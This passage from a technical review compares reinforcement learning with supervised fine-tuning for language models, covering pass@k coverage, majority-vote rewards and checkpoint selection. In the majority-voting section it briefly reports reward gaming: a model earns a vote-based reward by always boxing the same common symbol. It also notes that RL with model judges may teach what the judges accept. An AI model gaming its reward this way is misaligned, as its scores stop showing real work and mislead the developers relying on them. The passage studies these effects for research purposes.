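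Kim and colleagues' explanation starts from the mixed groups. Early in training, a batch may contain one problem that the model solves in 2 of 256 responses and several that it solves in about 100. The hard problem will usually produce eight wrong responses and no signal, so the easier problems determine the update. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, that update can make the correct answer to the hard one even less likely. After RL, the models' final answers were less varied at every level of difficulty, including on problems they nearly always got wrong.

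Kim and colleagues conclude that RL improves the easier problems at the expense of the hardest. Their results clearly show no gains on hard problems, but the evidence of losses on the test set is weak. Of 18 test problems with one to four correct responses before RL, three had none afterwards. If those 18 were spread evenly over counts of one to four and their success rates hadn't changed, chance alone would produce two or three such cases. The number of unsolved test problems rose only from 14 to 15, so at least two previously unsolved problems were solved after RL.

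SFT can have the same effect. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on correct solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, using only problems that the smaller model had solved at least once. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the original model caught up as the number of tries grew. Accuracy on seven of the same 18 hard problems fell to zero, which is harder to attribute to chance.

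A version that DeepSeek had trained on up to 800,000 R1 solutions lost only two of the 18. It solved 21 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 tries, compared with 17 for the original. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge in the R1 solutions. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's data set was also more than 25 times as large.

### Does RL only reweight?

In the ideal solution, correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so the trained model would write the same correct solutions as before, only more often. SFT on a sample of the model's own correct solutions should then work about as well as RL. Kim and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 1.5B model on up to eight of its own correct solutions per training problem. They also fine-tuned it on correct solutions written by its RL-trained version.

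| 1.5B model | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| SFT on its own correct solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| RL | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| SFT on the RL version's solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% |

(The paper also gives 60.6% for the original model on the test problems, a small difference beside the 11-point gap between SFT and RL.)

Training the model on its own correct solutions helped mostly on the problems it had trained on. The 3B model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. It scored 58.7% on the test problems after SFT on its own solutions, 63.6% after RL, and 64.5% after SFT on the RL version's solutions.

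These results count against the view that RL only makes existing solutions more frequent. Part of the gap could come from the training method. When Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on correct responses sampled during training worked better than fine-tuning on ones collected at the start, and GRPO, which also penalizes wrong responses, worked better still. But SFT on the RL version's solutions came close to RL using the same method as SFT on the model's own solutions, so the RL version's solutions must have been better training material. Kim and colleagues couldn't identify what made them better. They weren't longer than the original model's solutions, and they used fewer phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify".

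Yue and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a smaller test. They measured the original model's perplexity on 16 responses from an RL model to each of two AIME problems. These responses were about as predictable to the original model as its own more typical responses, which suggests that it could already have written them.

Both findings can be true, because small chances of error add up over a long solution. If the original model makes each of 50 familiar choices correctly 90% of the time, it completes the solution only 0.5% of the time. Raising each probability to 99% through RL increases that to 61%. RL can therefore give a model better solutions, which the original would hardly ever have finished, even if its coverage of final answers at 256 tries doesn't change.

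### The same pattern in recall of facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested RL on factual questions that models had to answer briefly and without reasoning. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling five responses per question and using a larger language model to judge them. They removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training data.

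Majority voting over 32 responses barely improved the original models' accuracy, and 64 votes did no better than eight. The most common answer was evidently wrong on most of the questions the models missed. RL still raised accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is direct evidence that RL can improve a model's accuracy even when voting barely helps.

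After RL, the models often did as well in one or two tries as they had in 16 or 32 before, but this advantage had narrowed by 256 tries. RL mostly increased the frequency of answers that the models already gave occasionally. Of the questions that the original models got wrong with greedy decoding, RL corrected about 52% when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, and between 6% and 13% when it had never appeared. A success rate of up to 2.3% is compatible with getting no correct answers in 128 samples, so some of the answers that never appeared may just have been rare.

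RL didn't reliably help on SimpleQA, a harder benchmark on which the original models scored between 3.6% and 5.4%. It also helped much less when the reward required an exact match with the reference answer. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions then rose only to 32.1%, because the checker rejected correct answers that were worded differently, so RL couldn't learn from them.

The most useful training questions were among the hardest. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from different groups. Training only on questions with no correct answer in 128 samples produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 31% for questions that the model answered correctly at least half the time. A mixed group is unlikely for any one of these hard questions, but rare successes add up over many questions and passes. With 1,800 questions and an average success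 rate of 0.5%, eight passes with five responses per question would yield about 360 correct responses even if the model never improved. A correct response would get a weight of +2 if the other four in its group were wrong.

Kim and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved on the hard problems themselves, whereas Yang and colleagues measured how much training on hard problems improved accuracy on others. A problem can therefore be worth including in RL even if the model rarely learns to solve it.

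In the same experiment, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own newly sampled correct answers achieved between 18% and 44% of RL's gain on Natural Questions. The answers contained no reasoning, so better solutions can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues attribute much of it to the negative weights RL gives wrong answers.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Some developers have questions but no answer key, so they use the model's own majority answer as the reward. With this reward, RL improves accuracy only where the majority answer is correct. On 42 problems, Model C gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. Multiplying the odds of the majority answer by 20 would raise the wrong answer to 97% and reduce the correct one to 3%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that, under idealized updates, repeated training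 of this kind makes the model converge on its initial majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to benchmark questions without using their answers, an approach it calls test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, and the most frequent answer became the label. GRPO then trained the model on 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for each that matched the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

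The initial majority answer was right on about 37% of the AIME problems, so most of the rise to 40.2% could come from giving that answer more consistently. But on AMC problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of its initial majority answers. The convergence proof can't explain this gain because it covers one problem at a time. If training on problems where the majority answer is right also improves the model on other problems, some wrong majority answers can become right.

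Zuo and colleagues emphasize that the rewards were mostly accurate even when the labels weren't. On AIME, 92% of the responses initially got the same reward they would have gotten if the label had been the true answer, because wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either. But mostly accurate rewards can still reinforce a wrong answer. If 5% of responses are correct, 17% share the most frequent wrong answer and the rest are scattered, the reward is accurate for 78% of responses, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer and every correct response gets a negative weight.

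Some of the improvement may have come from finishing within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B model scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that difficulty wasn't its main problem. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems rose by 45.3 points to 71.2%, compared with a gain of 16.8 points on the hardest level.

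When the majority is wrong, GRPO's weights make the error increasingly hard to undo. *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that as agreement grows, the weight on the majority answer approaches zero while the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit. If 63 of 64 responses agree, each of the 63 gets a weight of +0.13 and the remaining one gets −7.9. If that one was correct, the update pushes hard against the correct answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this kind of failure. *JURY-RL* also describes how a model can earn the reward without solving anything, by putting the same common symbol in the answer box every time.

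*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that training with vote-based rewards often helps early on but collapses if it continues for long, and that the same algorithm can be safe with few problems and fail with many. In the paper's simulations, models that started out confident never collapsed.

More votes can't correct a wrong modal answer. That takes outside information, because the votes alone don't distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round when nothing checks it, and that a different answer can replace it as the label when tools are used for verification.

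## Predicting the gain from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

If RL turns coverage into single-sample accuracy, a model with low pass@1 and high coverage after SFT should gain a lot from RL. A developer could then choose between SFT checkpoints by sampling from them instead of running RL on each. In math experiments, checkpoints with higher coverage are usually more accurate after RL. But some models with nearly equal coverage had very different results, and one model stopped giving a whole class of correct answers during RL, although it had given them in almost a quarter of its attempts before.

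### Coverage and final accuracy in math models

Kang and colleagues tested this forecast by training hundreds of models over more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on worked math solutions, then trained them with GRPO for three passes over a set of problems. Each RL run took up to five days, and they repeated it at least four times for each SFT setup and kept the best result. They averaged pass@1 over seven math benchmarks, from GSM8K to the 2025 AIME, and estimated pass@64 from 256 responses per problem.

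One set of experiments drew all SFT examples from the same collection and varied the number of examples and how often each was repeated. Another kept the training fixed and varied the choice of examples, using the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. For each measure taken before RL, a rank correlation then compared how it ordered the models with their order by pass@1 after RL. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

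| Model and what varied in SFT | pass@1 | pass@64 | Loss on held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, number of examples and passes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral, number of examples and passes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

Pass@64 ranked the models better than pass@1 every time. Held-out loss, which measures how improbable a model finds solutions kept out of its training, did almost as well and needs no sampling. Kang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to half the models and used it to predict the final accuracy of the rest. Among the Mistral models in the second row, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation, compared with 57% for pass@64 and 29% for pass@1. For Llama, held-out loss explained 88% and pass@64 87%. Loss on reference solutions is a poor measure of how many problems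 a model solves now, but here a rise in it was a sign of overfitting that limited later gains. Held-out loss can't rank models trained on different kinds of solutions, because it also depends on how closely the held-out solutions resemble those in each model's training data.

Each of these correlations comes from only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.92, and about 0.3 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.78. Pass@64 had the higher correlation in all four comparisons, which is better evidence than the size of any one margin.

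The correlations also concern accuracy after RL, not the gain. Suppose two checkpoints both have a pass@64 of 80%, one has a pass@1 of 40% and the other 60%, and RL takes both to 65%. The first gains 25 points and the second gains 5, but only because the first started with a lower pass@1, which doesn't make it a better starting point for RL.

Choosing by pass@1 can still go wrong, because some kinds of SFT raise it without preparing the model for RL. In one comparison on MATH-500, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower after SFT than models trained on repeated ones, but about 6 points higher after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also raised pass@1 quickly but led to lower final accuracy. However, in most experiments, two passes over half the examples gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

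In one of the Mistral experiments, Kang and colleagues trained on a small number of the shortest solutions, and pass@1 fell below its level before SFT. With more examples, it recovered and then improved. Accuracy after RL also dipped, so RL did not repair the drop, and accuracy after RL took more SFT examples to recover than accuracy before RL did.

SFT raised Qwen3's pass@1 substantially, but accuracy after RL hardly changed with the number of SFT examples. The choice of examples mattered somewhat, since training on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, improved the final result, while other choices made it worse. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the correlations, so those describe two models for which SFT made more of a difference.

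### Following one model through pretraining

The Harvard study *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* controlled all of the model's training data by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. The researchers used 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved intermediate checkpoints. They ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL from each checkpoint. SFT normally used one worked solution per problem, but they also tried it with all the available solutions, about 23 per problem.

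RL helped even at a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on GSM8K but was clearly behind on the harder MATH problems.

Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, and the researchers suggest using pass@k to test whether RL will work, since measuring it takes little compute. But later checkpoints had been trained on more text and were presumably better in many ways, so other measures might have predicted the result equally well. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher on MATH than the smaller model both before and after RL, but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining did increase its gain.

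The gain from RL also depended on chance. Two RL runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint differed only in their random seed. One improved substantially on both pass@1 and pass@32, while the other hardly improved on pass@1 and got worse on pass@32. No measurement of the starting checkpoint could have predicted both results, and the developer could not have spotted the failure from the rewards on the training problems, which were almost identical. This dependence on the seed had disappeared by 10 billion tokens, but the main results for earlier checkpoints include only the successful seeds, which makes the relationship between coverage and outcome look more reliable than it was.

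In the study's best-known result, RL raised pass@32 on GSM8K only when SFT hadn't come first. But SFT had already raised pass@32 a great deal, so SFT followed by RL didn't leave the model with much less coverage. From 10 billion tokens on, all three kinds of training ended at about the same level. The researchers suspect that the model had little left to discover through RL because it had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT.

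Which method was best depended on the number of solutions per problem. After SFT on all 23 solutions, the model had higher pass@8 and pass@32 than with any of the RL recipes, and adding RL after this SFT gave the best pass@1. Adding RL therefore helps someone who needs a single answer but hurts someone who can check 32.

Sampling more responses per problem during RL didn't raise the final accuracy. The researchers tried groups of 5 and 64 responses on problems that the model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts, and both group sizes led to about the same accuracy. The model learned more from each problem with the larger groups, but training used more computation.

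### Nearly equal coverage before RL, unequal results after it

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for 1 to 5.8 passes. They then trained every checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using three random seeds. Before RL, pass@64 was between 89.7% and 93.2% for every checkpoint, so it was almost no use for choosing between them.

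They also measured entropy at the start of the response. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. The table shows averages over the three seeds on 40 HumanEval+ problems.

| Passes of SFT | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | pass@10 in a larger test, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
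| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% → 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% → 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% → 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% → 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% → 55.3% |

Judged by the scores recorded during RL, longer SFT was very harmful. In one seed, the checkpoint with the least SFT kept a pass@1 between 28% and 34%, while the checkpoint with the most SFT fell to 2% within 200 steps. That checkpoint was the worst starting point for RL, even though it had the highest pass@1 beforehand.

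In the larger test, with 128 responses per problem instead of 20, the difference between the least and most trained checkpoints shrinks from 32.5 points to 4.4. RL also lowered pass@10 at every SFT depth. After RL, the most trained checkpoint scored higher in this test than it ever did during the run, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of responses. Long SFT probably does cause harm, but how much is uncertain.

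Aphale and Liu recommend entropy as a better guide than pass@1. Over the 15 runs, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the highest pass@10 during RL. The correlation for pass@1 was slightly stronger but negative, at −0.75. Entropy is safer only in that a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest entropy gets a good one, whereas picking the one with the highest pass@1 gets the worst.

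The proposed explanation is that GRPO needs groups with both correct and wrong responses. At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight contain only wrong responses and provide no training signal. This explains why a model that has fallen to 2% stays there, but not why it fell from 19%, since most groups would still have been mixed at that rate. Before RL, the model solved only 19% of the problems in one try but about 90% in 64, so it was not simply repeating itself.

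Low entropy didn't have the same effect on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Longer SFT more than halved its entropy, from 0.399 to 0.185, yet pass@10 after RL stayed between 84% and 88% and was lowest for the checkpoint with the least SFT. This model started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, so nearly all its groups would have been mixed if its success rates were similar across problems. Raising entropy didn't make RL work for the Qwen model. With label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token, its most trained checkpoint reached a pass@1 of 60% before RL, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% once RL began.

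### Lost plasticity after very long SFT

Some researchers describe such failures as a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training can no longer change the model effectively. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared a 4-billion-parameter math model after 2 and after 32 passes of SFT. Before RL, average pass@1 over eight benchmarks was similar, at 9.1% after 2 passes and 10.0% after 32. RL raised the 2-pass model's average to 17.0%, but the 32-pass model's to only 14.9%.

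During RL, the model with 32 passes of SFT had larger gradients, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of rigidity, but lower coverage may be part of the explanation. On MATH-500, the model with more SFT had a slightly higher pass@1, but its coverage, the share of problems solved in repeated tries, was 27.0%, compared with 30.5% for the model with less SFT. Choosing the model with higher coverage would therefore have given the better starting point for RL in this experiment.

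Most of the damage could be repaired before RL. Setting every weight halfway between its pretrained and fine-tuned values, similar to the averaging Dang and colleagues used, raised the result after RL from 14.9% to 17.0%. Also resetting a few neurons to their pretrained state raised it to 17.5%. Before RL, the repaired model's pass@1 was only 5.4%, about half that of the model it came from, so pass@1 would have been a very poor predictor of the result after RL.

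Thirty-two passes at a constant learning rate is far more SFT than usual. The evidence from another task is also less clear. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use tools in customer service, the version with too much SFT finished 8 points behind on retail tasks but almost 4 points ahead on airline tasks.

### Multiplication that RL couldn't teach

RL with a checked reward can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces. The blog post *GRPO, SFT, and teaching reasoning through arithmetic* shows this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. Some puzzles need only addition and subtraction, such as making 71 from 67, 69 and 69. Others need multiplication or division, such as 82 from 48, 13 and 10. The author tested Qwen2.5-3B-Base with ten tries per puzzle, before and after SFT and RL. Each table cell gives pass@1, then pass@10.

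| Puzzle | Original model | RL alone | SFT alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, three numbers | 12.9%, 73.4% | 80.2%, 98.9% | 8.6%, 19.1% | 87.0%, 89.4% |
| Addition, four numbers | 3.4%, 21.4% | 44.1%, 85.7% | 4.6%, 19.6% | 43.8%, 51.8% |
| Multiplication, three numbers | 1.5%, 13.5% | 0%, 0% | 23.8%, 36.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Multiplication, four numbers | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 2.0%, 5.1% | 0%, 0% |

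The forecast was correct for multiplication with four numbers, where coverage was zero before RL and remained zero afterward. With three numbers, the original model sometimes succeeded, but at a success rate of 1.5%, only about 6% of groups of four responses would contain a correct one. RL reduced the share of responses to these puzzles that contained a multiplication or division sign from 22% to zero.

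The author then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 solved puzzles that all required multiplication or division. The model could then solve some such puzzles, but in many of its correct solutions the only multiplication was by 1. Not counting those solutions, pass@10 on all the multiplication puzzles was about 11%. The model also became much worse at addition, which the examples didn't include.

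The result of RL after this SFT contradicted the forecast. On three-number puzzles, the fine-tuned model was better at multiplication than at addition, both in one try and in ten tries. RL then raised addition to 87% and reduced multiplication to zero. According to the author, RL suppressed multiplication because most of the model's multiplications were wrong. This can remove correct answers too, because training that makes a multiplication sign less likely on one puzzle also makes it less likely on others. RL therefore didn't preserve what the model had learned from the examples SFT had added. The experiment was small, and repeated runs might turn out differently.

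### RL that went beyond the starting model's coverage

In other experiments, RL improved models more than the forecast allows. The programming model in *AceReason-Nemotron* still outperformed its SFT version even at 1,024 tries. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gain in writing program specifications, which state what counts as a correct output without saying how to compute it. The models wrote these specifications in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. An attempt counted as correct if it compiled, passed a set of tests and passed review by several language models.

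A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 18.7% of 300 test problems on one try after SFT and 65.7% after RL. With 256 tries, it solved 85.7% after SFT and 96.3% after RL. The RL version solved 33 problems that the SFT version did not, while the reverse was true of only one problem, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The SFT version's score was still rising at 256 tries, so it might have solved some of those 33 problems with more tries.

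RL also rewarded approval by the judges, so some of this gain could come from the model learning what they accept. Experts found errors in ten of 100 accepted specifications. But pass@1 also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a benchmark that compares specifications with reference versions on test cases, without judges. Most of the pass@1 gain therefore seems real, although Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the 256-try comparison on Verina.

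Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality. On 100 such questions, with 64 tries at each, the original model solved 77. After RL on 200 training questions it solved 81, and after SFT on expert solutions to the same 200 questions it solved 73.

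RL gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. The comparison between RL and SFT is stronger, with nine questions that only the RL version solved and one that only the SFT version solved. SFT also made the model's searches much less varied. In 64 tries at a question, the SFT version used about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after RL.

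Zhai and colleagues present this as evidence that RL can expand what an agent is able to do. But the model began with a pass@1 of 36.3% and coverage of 77%, conditions in which RL should raise pass@1. Its pass@1 instead fell to 33.5% after RL. On MATH-500, which wasn't part of the training, coverage stayed at 84 problems out of 100.

### Why the results differ

The number of steps in a task could explain some of the disagreement. Suppose RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 98%. On a 10-step task, the success rate goes from 35% to 82%, but at least one of 256 tries would almost certainly have succeeded before RL. On a 100-step task, the success rate goes from about 0.003% to 13%, and the chance of at least one success in 256 tries rises from 0.7% to nearly 100%. The same improvement looks like sharpening on the short task and a new ability on the long one. A model can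 learn the steps on easier problems and use them on harder ones that it never solved during training.

Long solutions can't be the only reason, since olympiad problems need them too, and Yue and colleagues found slightly lower coverage on those problems after RL. The reward may also matter. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, for example 0.1 for a specification that didn't compile and 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests. For the 27-billion-parameter model, 37% of the groups on specification problems contained no fully correct response, but the rewards still differed within 88% of those groups. The model could therefore learn from them, whereas with a reward of 1 or 0 every response would have scored 0 and provided no training signal. Wang and colleagues also had the model repair its failed attempts using error messages, which can lead to correct specifications that it would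 rarely write from the problem alone.

The studies also used different RL problems. Wang and colleagues went once through 8,579 problems that the model hadn't seen in SFT. The Harvard study and the one by Shao and colleagues reused SFT questions in RL, and coverage didn't grow. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems for much longer, and most of the loss in coverage came late in the run. These results suggest using new problems and few passes. They also cast doubt on the idea that SFT itself prevents RL from expanding coverage, because both the specification model and the *AceReason-Nemotron* model had gone through SFT first.

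Finally, lucky guesses probably inflate the starting model's coverage more in mathematics than in programming or specification writing, so RL appears to have less room to improve on math problems. The studies differ in several of these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

### Rules of thumb

A high ratio of pass@64 to pass@1 is a misleading sign of a large gain from reinforcement learning when success is rare. A model that solves every problem 0.01% of the time has a ratio of almost 64, close to the highest possible, but its pass@64 is only 0.64%.

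The Countdown results show the same problem with ten tries. Before RL, the ratio of pass@10 to pass@1 was 9.0 for three-number multiplication, 6.3 for four-number addition and 5.7 for three-number addition. After RL, pass@1 was 0%, 44% and 80% respectively, so tasks with a higher ratio ended with a lower pass@1. Pass@10 alone would have ranked the three tasks correctly. In the Qwen run that collapsed, the ratio was also about 9 at the low point, compared with roughly 3 for the successful run.

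Subtracting pass@1 from coverage avoids this distortion, and shows how far pass@1 could rise if the model always gave the correct answers it now gives occasionally. Here is that gap for five experiments, together with what RL achieved:

| Experiment | pass@1 before RL | Coverage before RL | Gap | Change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontonis and colleagues, AIME | 57.3% | 90.0% (64 tries) | 32.7 | +7.6 |
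| Zhai and colleagues, two-step search | 36.3% | 77% (64 tries) | 40.7 | −2.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, 3B model on MATH-500 | 54.9% | 95.8% (256 tries) | 40.9 | +8.7 |
| Yue and colleagues, new olympiad problems | 10.2% | 69.1% (256 tries) | 58.9 | +18.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, specifications | 18.7% | 85.7% (256 tries) | 67.0 | +47.0 |

The largest gaps went with the largest gains. But of two gaps of about 41 points, one was followed by a gain of 8.7 points and the other by a loss of 2.8. RL closed 70% of the gap in the last experiment and under a third in the others. A wide gap therefore means there is room for improvement, but it doesn't predict how much of that gap a particular RL run will close.

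Fixed thresholds also have problems. Aphale and Liu suggest rejecting a checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18. In their own larger test, this rule would have rejected the Qwen checkpoint that performed best after RL, which had 1.9 passes of SFT and an entropy of 0.163. They also calculate that with groups of eight, more than half the groups provide no training signal if the model's success rate is below 8.3%. This calculation applies only to the success rate on a single problem, not to an average across problems. If a model solves a tenth of the problems 83% of the time and never solves the rest, its pass@1 is 8.3%, but only about 8% of its groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

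A developer can measure the share of mixed groups by sampling answers to a few hundred of the RL problems at the temperature and group size that RL will use. If almost no groups are mixed, the model can learn little from RL with a reward of 1 or 0. But having many mixed groups doesn't guarantee a gain, as the loss of multiplication after SFT suggests.

A short trial run can catch such failures. In the Qwen run that collapsed, pass@1 had already fallen from 18.7% to 8.5% by step 50, well before step 150, when Aphale and Liu suggest checking whether entropy has more than halved. It helps to track each kind of problem separately, because in the Countdown runs a large gain in addition could have hidden the loss of multiplication. A trial is less useful for choosing between healthy checkpoints because, as Kang and colleagues warn, the one that improves fastest at first may not finish best. They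 suggest ranking the candidates by pass@64 instead. To predict final scores as well, a developer can complete RL on a few candidates and fit a line from their pass@64 to their final scores.
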